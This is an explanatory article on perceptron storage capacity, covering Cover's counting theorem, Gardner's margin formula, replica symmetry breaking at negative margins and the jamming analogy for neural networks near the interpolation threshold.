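# Perceptron capacity, margin and jamming as a model for neural networks near the interpolation threshold

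## What does it mean for a network to run out of capacity?

The capacity of a neural network is the number of training examples it can fit relative to its number of adjustable parameters. The idea is oldest, and the theory most complete, for the perceptron, a classifier from the late 1950s with a single layer of weights. A perceptron can almost always reproduce every label when it has few examples to fit and almost never when it has many, and in a large perceptron the change is abrupt. In the 1980s statistical physicists began studying this change with methods they had developed for disordered magnets. Later work connected it to jamming, the transition in which loose grains, droplets or spheres become a rigid packing under compression. Deep networks have a similar threshold in size, below which training leaves part of the data unfitted and above which it fits everything. Theorists use the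 perceptron as a model for these larger networks because it is the case they can solve.

### Patterns, labels and load

A perceptron takes an input x, a list of N numbers, multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the total. The N weights form a vector w. The inputs with w·x = 0 form a hyperplane through the origin (a line when N = 2, a plane when N = 3), and the output depends on which side of it an input falls. A *pattern* is one training example, an input x with a label y of +1 or −1. The perceptron classifies the pattern correctly when y(w·x) is positive. Classifying P patterns correctly therefore means satisfying P inequalities in N unknown weights. The ratio α = P/N, the number of patterns per weight, is the *load*.

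In the standard model, every component of every input is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance one, and a fair coin decides each label. Random labels are useful for measuring capacity because no rule connects them to the inputs. A classifier that fits a thousand photographs of cats and dogs may have found a rule that covers most of them at once, so its success tells us little about how much arbitrary information it can hold. *Introduction to the dynamics of disordered systems* (Folena, Manacorda and Zamponi, 2022) treats the random perceptron as a benchmark for whether a machine can learn noise. Researchers still use random data and labels to study much bigger systems. The experiments in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) include training on uniformly random data, where generalisation can contribute nothing to the measured capacity. *Feature Learning beyond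 the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) assigns random labels to whole classes of images to measure how well a trained network has separated the classes.

### Counting the labellings a hyperplane can produce

The number of random patterns a perceptron with N weights can fit can be calculated exactly if only the signs of the outputs have to be right. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) fixed P inputs and counted how many of their 2^P possible labellings some hyperplane through the origin can produce. He assumed only that the inputs are in *general position*, meaning that every subset of N or fewer inputs is linearly independent. Gaussian inputs satisfy this condition with probability one.

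Call the number of achievable labellings L(P, N), and add one more input to the P already there. Take any achievable labelling of the old inputs. Perhaps one of the hyperplanes that produce it can turn until it passes exactly through the new input, without crossing an old one on the way. Then a tiny tilt puts the new input on either side, and the old labelling extends in two ways. If no hyperplane can do this, the side of the new input is already settled and the labelling extends in one way only. The labellings that extend in two ways are those that a hyperplane can produce while passing through a prescribed point. That requirement uses up one degree of freedom, so there are L(P, N−1) of them. Hence

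L(P+1, N) = L(P, N) + L(P, N−1).

This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle. Starting from L(1, N) = 2, a single input that can take either label, it gives a sum of binomial coefficients, and division by 2^P turns the count into a probability. The chance that P patterns with random labels are separable in N dimensions is

2^(1−P) × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Cover traced the proof to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli, who had counted the regions into which hyperplanes divide space. The two counts are the same one seen from opposite sides. Each input defines a hyperplane in the space of weights, P inputs cut that space into regions, and all the weight vectors in one region produce one labelling.

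Take N = 5 and P = 10. The sum is 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 + 126 = 256, and 2^9 is 512, so the probability is exactly one half. The same happens whenever P = 2N, because the sum then covers the lower half of a symmetric row of Pascal's triangle. When P is at most N the sum covers the whole row and every labelling is achievable. What changes with N is the steepness of the fall between these regimes, as the formula shows when the load is slightly below, at and slightly above 2:

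| Weights N | Load 1.8 | Load 2 | Load 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 50% | 38% |
| 50 | 86% | 50% | 17% |
| 500 | 99.96% | 50% | 0.13% |

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) replaces the binomial sum with a Gaussian integral. The probability then depends on (2N − P)/√P, so the range of loads over which it falls from near one to near zero narrows in proportion to 1/√N. Cover considered adding random patterns one at a time until the perceptron can no longer fit them all. The largest number it fits follows the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to produce N heads. Its mean is 2N and its standard deviation is √(2N), so a perceptron with 500 weights can fit about 1,000 patterns, give or take 32. Cover therefore proposed two patterns per weight as the perceptron's natural capacity, in agreement with earlier experiments at Stanford.

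Learning theory also measures capacity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest P for which some set of P inputs can take every possible labelling. For this perceptron it equals N, half of Cover's figure, because it requires all labellings to be achievable rather than just typical ones. With 500 weights and 900 patterns, only about four in ten thousand labellings are out of reach.

General position is a safe assumption for Gaussian inputs but a poor one for photographs or sound, which tend to occupy a small part of the space that contains them. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) redoes the count for such data. It defines capacity as the largest number of points for which, at almost every placement within the data set, at least half of all labellings are separable. This capacity is twice the smallest dimension that any non-negligible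 piece of the data spans. For inputs with 1,000 components of which only 10 are ever non-zero at once, that is 20 patterns, against 2,000 for Gaussian inputs. The lower figure is guaranteed even when all the points share the same ten non-zero components, and points spread over many such groups allow more labellings. Still, the figure of two patterns per weight is a property of random inputs and should be checked before it is applied to real ones.

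### Margin, gap and loss

Cover's count asks only for the right sign. A perceptron whose outputs barely have the right sign will err as soon as slight noise disturbs an input, so it is natural to ask for some distance as well. The *margin* κ is the least amount by which the output must agree with the label, and the *gap* is whatever the pattern has to spare beyond it:

r = y(w·x)/√N − κ.

A pattern with a positive gap is satisfied. A negative κ is also possible, and tolerates errors up to a limited size.

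A nonzero margin κ is meaningful only if the weights have a fixed length. Suppose that some w classifies every pattern correctly and that the smallest output, after each is multiplied by its label y, is 0.01. Multiplying w by 100 raises this to 1 without moving the hyperplane or changing any classification. Any perceptron that strictly separates the patterns could therefore reach any positive margin if its weights were scaled up. Any w at all could satisfy a negative margin if it were shrunk enough towards zero. The convention is therefore to fix the length of w at √N. The quantity y(w·x)/√N is then the distance from the input to the hyperplane, positive on the correct side. For a w chosen without regard to the patterns, this quantity has a standard deviation of one, which gives κ a natural unit. At κ = 0 only the signs of the outputs matter, so Cover did not need to fix the length of w.

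To turn a list of inequalities into something that an algorithm can minimise, physicists use the *quadratic hinge loss*, which Franz, Parisi and colleagues (2017), in *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems*, write as

H = ½ Σ r², summed only over the patterns with r < 0.

If κ = 0.5 and three patterns have signed outputs 1.2, 0.3 and −0.4, their gaps are 0.7, −0.2 and −0.9. The first pattern adds nothing to the loss, and the other two together add ½(0.04 + 0.81) = 0.425. The second pattern adds to the loss even though the perceptron classifies it correctly, because its output falls short of the margin. The loss is zero exactly when every pattern meets the margin.

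As N grows with α and κ fixed, the probability that a solution exists tends to one or to zero, as in Cover's table. The curve α_c(κ), the capacity at margin κ, separates these two cases in the plane of load and margin. The *satisfiable phase* lies below the curve, where the lowest possible loss is almost surely zero. The *unsatisfiable phase* lies above it, where even the best weights leave some patterns below the required margin. Cover's result gives α_c(0) = 2, and the capacity falls smoothly from there as the margin rises.

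### A particle among obstacles

*The simplest model of jamming* (Franz and Parisi, 2015) links the limit on classification to packed grains by reducing the packing problem to one moving particle. The particle moves on the surface of a sphere of radius √N in N dimensions. It must stay farther than a distance σ from each of αN fixed point obstacles, which are scattered at random over the same surface.

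This model is equivalent to the perceptron. The particle's position is the weight vector, whose fixed length keeps it on the sphere. Each pattern places an obstacle at the point opposite to yx, the input multiplied by its label (rescaled to lie on the sphere, which hardly alters it when N is large). Requiring the squared distance between particle and obstacle to exceed σ² = 2N + 2κ√N is then the same as requiring the gap to be positive, so the margin κ sets the size of the obstacles. Each obstacle bars the particle from exactly half of the sphere at κ = 0, about 84 per cent at κ = 1, and about 16 per cent at κ = −1. When κ is zero or above, each obstacle leaves a cap no larger than a hemisphere, and the overlap of these caps is a single convex region. When κ is below zero, the particle moves on a sphere with holes in it, and the free area can break up into separate pockets.

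Adding or enlarging obstacles shrinks the space available to the particle. Folena and colleagues describe the solutions as a lake in the loss landscape, a flat area at height zero, which contracts until its volume vanishes. At that point, called *jamming*, the constraints leave no room to move, and tightening them further makes the loss positive. Franz and colleagues point out that jamming requires continuous variables. A problem with discrete variables, such as colouring a map, has no volume that could shrink gradually to zero.

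For real spheres in a box the constraints concern pairs. The gap of a pair is the distance between the two centres minus the distance at which they touch, and the quadratic hinge loss is precisely the energy of soft spheres that repel one another in proportion to their overlap. (The energy as Franz and Parisi print it has a reversed sign inside the step function and would charge for the satisfied constraints; the charge belongs to the violated ones.) Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, extended the correspondence to deep networks. In short form it runs:

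| Packing | Network |
|---|---|
| positions of the particles | adjustable parameters |
| a pair of particles | a pattern |
| two particles kept apart | a satisfied pattern |
| overlap of two particles | shortfall of an unsatisfied pattern |
| energy | loss |
| density | load, P/N |
| short-range repulsion | quadratic hinge loss |
| long-range repulsion | cross-entropy loss |

The last row matters in practice because cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers. It stays slightly positive however well the network fits a pattern, just as a long-range force never falls to zero. Geiger and colleagues still find a transition with cross-entropy, but they expect its signature in the curvature of the loss to be less sharp. With the hinge loss, they train deep networks at a margin of ½ and don't constrain the length of the weights, so the network can enlarge its outputs freely and the ½ only sets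 a scale. Their transition therefore corresponds more closely to the perceptron at κ = 0 than to a perceptron with a positive margin.

### Existing, finding, predicting

In machine learning, the *interpolation threshold* is the model size or data size at which training can just fit every example. For a given set of P examples, we can express it as N*, the smallest number of parameters at which a given training procedure fits them all. Capacity depends only on whether weights that fit the examples exist, but N* also depends on whether the procedure finds them, so it can change with the procedure even when the network and the data stay the same.

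In the perceptron, one can directly compare the load at which solutions stop existing, α_c, with the load at which training stops finding them. To measure the second, one runs gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, from random starting weights and records how often it reaches zero loss. According to Folena and colleagues, this success rate also drops sharply at a critical load, which can never exceed α_c. The two loads coincide for positive margins. For negative margins, gradient descent fails first, so there is a range of loads where solutions exist but it does not find them. The time gradient descent needs also diverges as the load approaches its own threshold, so runs with a fixed number of steps will underestimate the limit even where the two loads coincide. The gap between the loads is harder to measure for deep networks. Geiger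 and colleagues cite hand-built networks that fit P random patterns with a number of parameters comparable to P, and note that nobody had established whether training would find solutions with so few parameters.

A network can fit its training examples without predicting new ones well. The usual measure of prediction is the generalisation error, the probability of a mistake on a new example from the same source. With coin-flip labels, this error is one half at every load, even when the network fits the training set perfectly. With real labels, it can peak close to the interpolation threshold and be low on both sides of it.

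Cover also asked whether the P patterns a perceptron has fitted determine the label of a new input, or whether some of the hyperplanes that fit them put it on one side and some on the other. The new input is undecided when the labelling of the P patterns can be extended to it in both ways. If every achievable labelling is equally likely, the share of labellings that leave it undecided is L(P, N−1)/L(P, N). For N = 5 and P = 10 that is 130/256, or about one half. In a large perceptron the share is close to one up to load 2 and then declines as 1/(α − 1). At load 3 a random labelling is almost never separable, and the rare one that is separable still leaves half of all new inputs undecided. Cover concluded that the common intuition that a large number of training patterns determines the classifier is misleading for random labels. He deliberately left out of the calculation that examples of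 one category tend to cluster and that training tends to place the hyperplane midway between the categories, both of which help a classifier on real data.

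## How does capacity shrink as the required margin grows?

Cover's count gives the capacity at κ = 0, where every region that the patterns cut out of weight space holds solutions, however thin it is. At a positive margin the size of the region matters too, because the weight vector must keep a distance κ from every wall. In 1987 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner found a way to calculate the capacity at any margin. She followed the volume of the set of solutions as patterns accumulate, and later extended the work with Bernard Derrida. For κ of zero or more, the result is

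1/α_c(κ) = ∫ from −κ to ∞ of Dt (t + κ)²,

where Dt stands for the standard normal measure, e^(−t²/2) dt/√(2π). Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, sets out the full derivation, which has three main steps: finding the right average, computing it with copies of the perceptron, and locating the load at which the volume vanishes.

### The typical volume

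The *Gardner volume* V is the fraction of weight vectors on the sphere of radius √N that satisfy every pattern at margin κ. With no patterns V is 1, and each new pattern removes part of the remaining volume. Since V depends on which patterns are drawn, the theory uses its typical value for large N.

The mean of V is easy to compute but misleading. A fixed weight vector satisfies one random pattern with probability Φ(−κ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the mean of V is Φ(−κ)^P. At κ = 0 this is 2^(−P), which shows no threshold at any load. The 2^P possible labellings divide the sphere among them, so their shares add up to one and average 2^(−P). This holds even at load 3, where almost every labelling has no region and a tiny minority accounts for the whole average.

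Products of random numbers behave in the same way. If 100 independent numbers are each equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the mean of their product is exactly 1. But a typical draw has about fifty of each, which gives a product of about 0.75^50, or six in ten million. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a sum of many independent terms stays close to its mean. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, apply this reasoning to V, which shrinks with each added pattern. The mean of ln V, divided by N, approaches a fixed number s as N grows, and the typical volume is about e^(Ns). Because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, the mean of V still gives an upper bound of α ln Φ(−κ) on s.

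Any positive load makes s negative, so solutions occupy an exponentially small share of the weight space even well below capacity. Capacity is the load at which s falls to minus infinity. *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues, 2025) describes V at this point as decaying faster than exponentially in N.

### Copies of the perceptron

Averaging a logarithm over all possible patterns is hard. The *replica trick* replaces it with averages of powers, through the identity

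ln V = lim (Vⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0.

When n is a positive whole number, Vⁿ is the probability that n weight vectors, chosen independently and uniformly on the sphere, all satisfy the same P patterns. Physicists call these vectors replicas. They compute the average of Vⁿ for whole n, obtain a formula in n, and then let n shrink to zero. A formula derived for whole numbers is not guaranteed to hold near zero, so the result needed a separate proof.

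The outputs of n weight vectors on one random pattern are Gaussian with variance one, and the correlation between the outputs of vectors a and b is their *overlap*, q_ab = (w_a·w_b)/N. The patterns therefore affect the average only through the overlaps. For large N, only the mean and variance of the input components matter, so the same calculation covers inputs made of +1s and −1s. Vectors with a high overlap tend to pass or fail a pattern together, which raises the chance that all n pass, but high overlaps are rare because randomly chosen vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Both effects are exponential in N, so a single set of overlaps dominates the average.

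Gardner assumed that every pair of replicas has the same overlap q. This assumption is *replica symmetry*. Each output can then be written as √q t + √(1−q) z, where all replicas share the Gaussian number t and each has its own z. For a given t the replicas pass independently of one another, so the probability that all n pass is an nth power, and the limit n → 0 turns that power into a logarithm. The result is

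s = min over q of { ½[ln(1−q) + q/(1−q)] + α ∫ Dt ln Φ(−u) }, with u = (κ + √q t)/√(1−q).

The first term comes from the rarity of vectors with overlap q, and the second from the patterns. The relevant q minimizes the expression because the number of replica pairs, n(n−1)/2, is negative when n lies between 0 and 1. If the number of pairs were positive, q would maximize the expression, since the most probable overlap dominates.

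The value of q at the minimum is also the overlap between two solutions picked at random for the same patterns. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q = α(1−q) ∫ Dt [φ(u)/Φ(−u)]²,

where φ is the normal density. At κ = 0 and a very low load, q is about 0.64α, so two random solutions are almost perpendicular. As the load rises, the solutions crowd together and q increases.

### The load at which the volume vanishes

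The solution space shrinks to a point as q approaches 1. In this limit √(1−q) goes to zero, so u goes to plus infinity wherever t is above −κ and to minus infinity wherever t is below it. The ratio φ(u)/Φ(−u) is close to u when u is large and positive, and close to zero when u is large and negative. Multiplied by (1−q), its square therefore tends to (t + κ)² above −κ and to zero below. What remains of the equation for q is

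1 = α ∫ from −κ to ∞ of Dt (t + κ)²,

which is Gardner's formula. Expanding the square leaves three standard integrals, of 1, t and t² over the same range, equal to Φ(κ), φ(κ) and Φ(κ) − κφ(κ). Together they give the closed form

1/α_c(κ) = (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ),

which Nakajima (2025) also derives in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron*. Franz and Parisi print the integrand with a minus sign, as (h − κ)². That version would put the capacity at 2.97 for κ = 0.5, well above its value of 2 at κ = 0, which is impossible because a stricter requirement can't make the problem easier.

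If a weight vector is chosen without regard to the patterns, its signed outputs follow a standard normal distribution. The integral is then the average squared shortfall from the margin over all patterns, with satisfied patterns counting as zero. At capacity, P times this average equals N. The capacity is therefore the load at which a random weight vector has a quadratic hinge loss (half the sum of the squared shortfalls) of N/2. At κ = 0, half of the patterns fall short, the average squared shortfall is ½, and the capacity is 2, in agreement with Cover.

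| Margin κ | Capacity α_c(κ) | 1/(1 + κ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 1.36 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

As the margin κ grows from zero, capacity falls fastest at first. The slope at κ = 0 is −8/√(2π), or about −3.2, and a margin of 0.1 reduces capacity by nearly 15 per cent. At large margins, capacity decays as 1/κ², so doubling the margin divides the number of patterns that can be stored by four.

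The last column of the table explains this decay. Suppose every signed output must equal κ exactly. With fewer patterns than weights, these P linear equations have solutions, and the shortest has a squared length of about κ²NP/(N − P). This is within the permitted squared length N when the load is at most 1/(1 + κ²), and a component perpendicular to all the inputs can make up any missing length, so all such loads are achievable. The true capacity is higher because outputs may also exceed the margin. Allowing this doubles the capacity at κ = 0 but adds almost nothing at κ = 2, since a random weight vector leaves nearly every pattern short of such a large margin.

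### The largest margin at a given load

In practice the numbers of patterns and weights are often fixed, and the margin is the unknown. The largest achievable margin follows from reading the curve in the other direction, because, as Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023) note in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, it is the inverse function of α_c(κ). For 1,000 patterns and 1,000 weights the load is 1, so κ must satisfy

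(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ) = 1.

The left side of the equation is 0.908 at κ = 0.4 and 1.040 at κ = 0.5. It reaches 0.999, close to the required 1, at κ = 0.47, so the largest margin for 1,000 patterns is about 0.47. With the same 1,000 weights, the largest margin would be 3.0 for 100 patterns, 1.03 for 500, 0.19 for 1,500 and 0.03 for 1,900.

A margin of 0.47 gives some protection against noise. If we add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 to every component of an input, the output also changes by a Gaussian amount of standard deviation 0.2. A pattern exactly at the margin is then misclassified about 1 per cent of the time, and a pattern beyond the margin less often. With 1,900 patterns the margin is smaller, and the same noise would cause a pattern at the margin to be misclassified more than 40 per cent of the time.

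The capacity α_c(κ) falls smoothly as the margin κ increases from zero, with derivatives of every order. When N is large, solutions still disappear abruptly once the load or the margin crosses this curve. At load 1, for example, a large perceptron can almost certainly reach a margin of 0.4 and almost certainly cannot reach 0.5.

### Why the formula is exact

The derivation takes the limit n → 0 and assumes a single overlap, without proving that either step is valid. Neither step introduces an error when κ ≥ 0, because the solutions then form a single convex region. Every point on the arc between two solutions is also a solution, so the solutions cannot fall into separate clusters with different overlaps.

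Shcherbina and Tirozzi (2003), in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem*, turned this picture into the first complete proof. They used the Brunn–Minkowski theorem, which constrains the slices of a convex body. If parallel planes cut a three-dimensional convex body, the square roots of the slices' areas form a concave function of position. In N dimensions, the same holds for the (N−1)th roots of the slices' volumes. The slices can therefore grow and then shrink, but they cannot shrink and then grow again. Shcherbina and Tirozzi deduce that a random solution, measured along any fixed direction, stays within a bounded distance of the average solution, even though the solutions lie on a sphere whose radius grows as √N. The overlap between two random solutions therefore settles on one value, as replica symmetry assumes.

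To derive the equation for q without replicas, they replaced each all-or-nothing constraint with a smooth penalty and compared systems that differ by one component. They then had to show that the volume stays the same when the smooth penalty is turned back into the all-or-nothing constraint. To their surprise, this was the hardest step technically, especially proving that the volume is no smaller than Gardner's formula predicts. The theorem confirms her expression for s at all loads up to α_c(κ) and shows that s goes to minus infinity above it.

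A shorter proof by Stojnic (2013), in *Another look at the Gardner problem*, gives the capacity without the volume. Attach a non-negative number λ to each pattern, with the squares of these numbers adding up to one, and add up λ times the amount by which each output falls below κ. The largest value of this sum over all choices of λ is positive exactly when some pattern is violated. A solution therefore exists if some weight vector makes that largest value zero or negative. The sum involves N × P random numbers, one for each component of each input. A comparison theorem for Gaussian processes allows Stojnic to replace them with just two random vectors, of N and P components. In the simpler problem the smallest possible value of the maximum is close to

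√(P/α_c(κ)) − √N.

If the load exceeds α_c(κ), this is positive and no solution exists, except with a probability that decays exponentially in N. To prove that solutions exist below α_c(κ), Stojnic exchanges the order of the minimum over weights and the maximum over λ, which requires convex sets. The surface of a sphere is not convex, but for a positive margin the solid ball can replace it, because stretching a shorter weight vector to full length only raises outputs that already meet the margin. For a negative margin this replacement fails, and the formula is only an upper bound on the capacity.

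Stojnic also treats a case from Gardner in which the labels and input components are more often +1 than −1. Capacity then increases, because lopsided labels are easier to fit. If 90% of both are +1, minimising his expression at κ = 0 gives a capacity of about 3.9 instead of 2. But each label carries only 0.47 bits of information instead of one, so the perceptron stores about 1.8 bits per weight, slightly less than the 2 bits it stores with balanced labels.

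### Weights restricted to +1 and −1

Convexity also depends on the weights being continuous. In a *binary* or *Ising* perceptron, each weight is either +1 or −1, so the weight vectors are the 2^N corners of a cube inside the sphere. The same half-spaces select the solutions, but getting from one solution to another by flipping weights may require passing through corners that violate some patterns. The problem is non-convex at every margin. It still has replica-symmetric equations, but s is now the logarithm of the number of solutions, divided by N, and it starts at ln 2 when there are no patterns.

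The continuous perceptron runs out of solutions at the load where q reaches 1, but the binary perceptron does not. Nakajima shows that for every κ ≥ 0, the binary perceptron's replica-symmetric equations have a unique solution when the load is below 2/π times the continuous capacity at the same margin, and none at or above it. As the load approaches this limit, q tends to 1 and s falls to minus infinity. Nakajima calls the limit the "critical capacity", and at κ = 0 it is 4/π, or about 1.27.

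Binary weights cannot reach a capacity of 4/π. N binary weights have 2^N settings, and each setting produces one labelling of the inputs. With 100 weights and 127 patterns, at most one labelling in about 130 million is achievable, so random labels can almost never be fitted. The capacity therefore cannot exceed 1. The replica-symmetric formula also breaks down before 4/π. If any solutions exist, the logarithm of their number cannot be negative, yet s falls below zero well before q reaches 1.

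In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard proposed that the binary perceptron's true capacity is the load at which s equals zero, which is about 0.833 at κ = 0. At that load, two typical solutions have an overlap of only 0.56, so they still differ in about 22 per cent of their weights. The binary perceptron therefore runs out of solutions while they are still far apart, unlike the continuous perceptron, whose last solutions converge on one point before they disappear.

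Proving the value 0.833 took much longer than proving Gardner's formula. The average number of solutions at κ = 0 is 2^(N−P), which drops below one only at load 1, so it overestimates the capacity. *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) traced the discrepancy to the centre of the solution set, whose position depends on the random patterns. Rare positions of this centre contribute most of the average. *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (Ding and Sun, 2018) avoided the problem by estimating the centre with an iterative algorithm and then counting only well-behaved solutions around it. It showed that solutions exist below the Krauth–Mézard value with a probability that stays above zero as N grows. *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (Xu, 2019) showed that the transition is sharp for inputs of +1s and −1s. Later work extended this result to Gaussian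 inputs, which raised Ding and Sun's probability to one.

An upper bound is harder to prove because it has to cover every solution. Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2024), in *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron*, obtained an upper bound of 0.847 from Shcherbina and Tirozzi's theorem about continuous weights. Huang obtained 0.833, but his proof and Ding and Sun's each assumed that an explicit function has its maximum where numerical plots suggest. Lucibello and Malatesta date the rigorous proof to 2024, when these two assumptions were still unproven. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, presents a computer-assisted proof of both, using interval arithmetic to carry guaranteed error bounds through every step. Huang's function was harder to check because it extends over an infinite plane and approaches its maximum value of zero very slowly in some directions.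 Shmalo changed coordinates to turn the plane into a bounded region that a computer could check piece by piece. Together with the earlier theorems, Shmalo's proof would place the capacity of the binary perceptron at κ = 0 between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

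## What changes when the margin is negative?

At κ = −0.5, a pattern counts as satisfied if its signed output is above −0.5, so it may lie on the wrong side of the hyperplane as long as it is not too far across. This raises the capacity from 2 patterns per weight at κ = 0 to about 4.7 at κ = −0.5 and about 36.5 at κ = −1.5. It also makes the capacity much harder to calculate, because the solutions no longer form a single convex region and Gardner's formula is only an upper bound.

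### Why convexity fails

Take two weight vectors that satisfy the same patterns, and let q be their overlap. The point halfway along the arc between them is their sum, rescaled to length √N. If the two vectors have signed outputs a and b on some pattern, the halfway point has the output

(a + b)/√(2 + 2q).

Since a and b are both at least κ, this output is at least κ√(2/(1 + q)), where the square root is never less than 1. If κ ≥ 0, the halfway point therefore also satisfies the pattern. If κ is negative, multiplying it by a number above 1 moves this lower bound further below zero, and the halfway point can fail. Suppose κ = −0.5 and two perpendicular solutions both have an output of −0.4 on some pattern. The output at the halfway point is −0.4 × √2, or about −0.57, which is below κ and so violates the pattern.

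The output stays at −0.4 along the straight line between the two solutions, which passes through the inside of the sphere. It violates the constraint only when the midpoint is stretched back to full length. Montanari, Zhong and Zhou (2021), in *Tractability from overparametrization*, explain the difference between positive and negative margins using a polytope, the flat-sided region defined by a set of linear inequalities. Finding the best positive margin means finding the shortest vector in a polytope that excludes the origin, and there is only one such vector. Finding the best negative margin means finding the longest vector in a polytope, which is a non-convex problem because many corners can each be farther from the origin than all the points near them.

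On the sphere, each pattern rules out a cap that covers a share Φ(κ) of the surface, which is 31 per cent at κ = −0.5 and 7 per cent at κ = −1.5. Removing caps smaller than half the sphere can leave separate regions of solutions. On a circle, for example, removing half-circles always leaves a single arc or nothing, but removing two opposite quarter-circles leaves two separate arcs. On a sphere in many dimensions, a region is cut off only when overlapping caps completely surround it, which takes many patterns. At low loads the solutions still have a simple arrangement. *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi, 2025) reports that earlier work found this arrangement to be star-shaped, meaning that arcs crossing no cap run from a central group of solutions to the others.

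### A small model of a non-convex network

Practitioners often add parameters to a neural network until stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, reaches zero training error. Training thus goes from hard to easy as the network grows. Montanari and colleagues were looking for the simplest setting that reproduces this change. A convex problem cannot show it, because efficient algorithms solve such a problem whenever a solution exists. A negative margin makes the perceptron's problem non-convex, as nonlinear hidden units do in a two-layer network, even though the perceptron has no hidden units.

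A perceptron with a negative margin can fit far more examples than a popular argument for why large networks can fit their data guarantees. The argument replaces the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights, so fitting P examples becomes solving P linear equations. These have a solution when there are more parameters than examples. For the perceptron, this guarantees solutions only up to load 1.

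A negative-margin perceptron can satisfy a pattern while misclassifying it, so Franz and colleagues do not regard it as a classifier. But Montanari and colleagues describe a case in which a negative margin is a natural target. If a hyperplane separates two classes with margin 0.3, and measurement noise then moves each input by up to 0.5, the noisy data may no longer be separable, but the original hyperplane still satisfies every pattern at a margin of −0.2.

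### Replica symmetry breaking

We could test Gardner's assumption of replica symmetry by drawing many pairs of solutions for the same patterns and measuring the overlap of each pair. If the assumption holds, every pair has the same overlap when N is large. If the solutions form clusters, solutions from the same cluster are more alike than solutions from different clusters, so the overlaps take at least two values. Physicists call this *replica symmetry breaking*.

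With the pairs sorted from least to most similar, the function q(x) gives the overlap of the pair a fraction x of the way up the list. Under replica symmetry, q(x) is constant. In *one-step* breaking, it has a single jump. For example, if q(x) is 0.6 below x = 0.3 and 0.9 above, 30 per cent of pairs come from different clusters and have overlap 0.6, while the other 70 per cent share a cluster and have overlap 0.9. Two-step breaking adds smaller clusters inside the clusters, which give a third overlap value. In *full* breaking, the nesting continues without end, and q(x) rises continuously over some range of x.

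In the replica calculation, this means dividing the n copies of the perceptron into groups, and the groups into smaller groups, with a separate overlap for each level. As n goes to zero, the group sizes become the values of x at which q(x) jumps. The log-volume s then depends on the function q(x) instead of a single number, and Gardner's expression is the special case where q(x) is constant.

We can check from within Gardner's solution whether its assumption is stable. Write G(u) for the ratio φ(u)/Φ(−u) that appeared in the equation for q, with the same u as before. The symmetric solution is stable against a gradual splitting of the overlaps only while

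α ∫ Dt [G(u)(G(u) − u)]² < 1.

The load at which this fails is the *de Almeida–Thouless line*, named after two physicists who found such an instability in a model of disordered magnets. As q tends to 1, the square bracket tends to 1 where t is above −κ and to 0 where t is below it, so the left side is α_c(κ)Φ(κ) at the load Gardner's formula gives. This equals 0.66 at κ = 0.5, exactly 1 at κ = 0, and 1.47 at κ = −0.5. It exceeds 1 at every negative margin, so replica symmetry fails there before the load reaches the value the formula predicts.

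### What happens as the load rises

Franz and colleagues mapped the phases of the perceptron by calculating how q(x) first departs from a constant. The departure must begin at an x below 1, because x is a fraction of pairs, and q(x) must rise from there, because the pairs are ordered by similarity. If the calculated slope is negative, q(x) cannot rise continuously and makes a single jump instead. If the calculated x is above 1, the clusters must have appeared abruptly at a lower load. Numerically, the slope changes sign near κ = −1.5, and abrupt transitions begin near κ = −2.05.

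At a mildly negative margin such as κ = −0.5, replica symmetry holds up to a load of about 3.95, where two random solutions have an overlap of about 0.90. Beyond this load, the overlaps spread continuously over a range of values, and the perceptron enters the full replica symmetry breaking phase. As the load approaches capacity, the largest overlap tends to 1 but smaller overlaps remain, so each of the smallest clusters shrinks to its own point. At κ ≥ 0, by contrast, all the solutions converge on a single point.

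Between κ = −1.5 and κ = −2.05, increasing the load first leads to a phase of one-step replica symmetry breaking. At κ = −1.7, for example, the single overlap starts to split gradually into two values at a load of about 29, roughly half the capacity. At a higher load, each cluster breaks up into a continuous hierarchy of smaller ones. This is the *Gardner transition*, which Elizabeth Gardner found in magnetic models before she turned to the perceptron.

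A strongly negative margin, below −2.05, brings three transitions:

- At the *dynamical transition*, the solutions split into a number of clusters that is exponential in N. Two random solutions almost never share a cluster, so nearly all pairs still have the same overlap, and Gardner's expression for s remains correct.
- At the *Kauzmann transition*, the number of clusters that hold most of the volume is no longer exponential. Two random solutions now share a cluster with a probability above zero, and Gardner's expression for s fails.
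- At the Gardner transition, each cluster breaks up into a hierarchy, as at milder margins.

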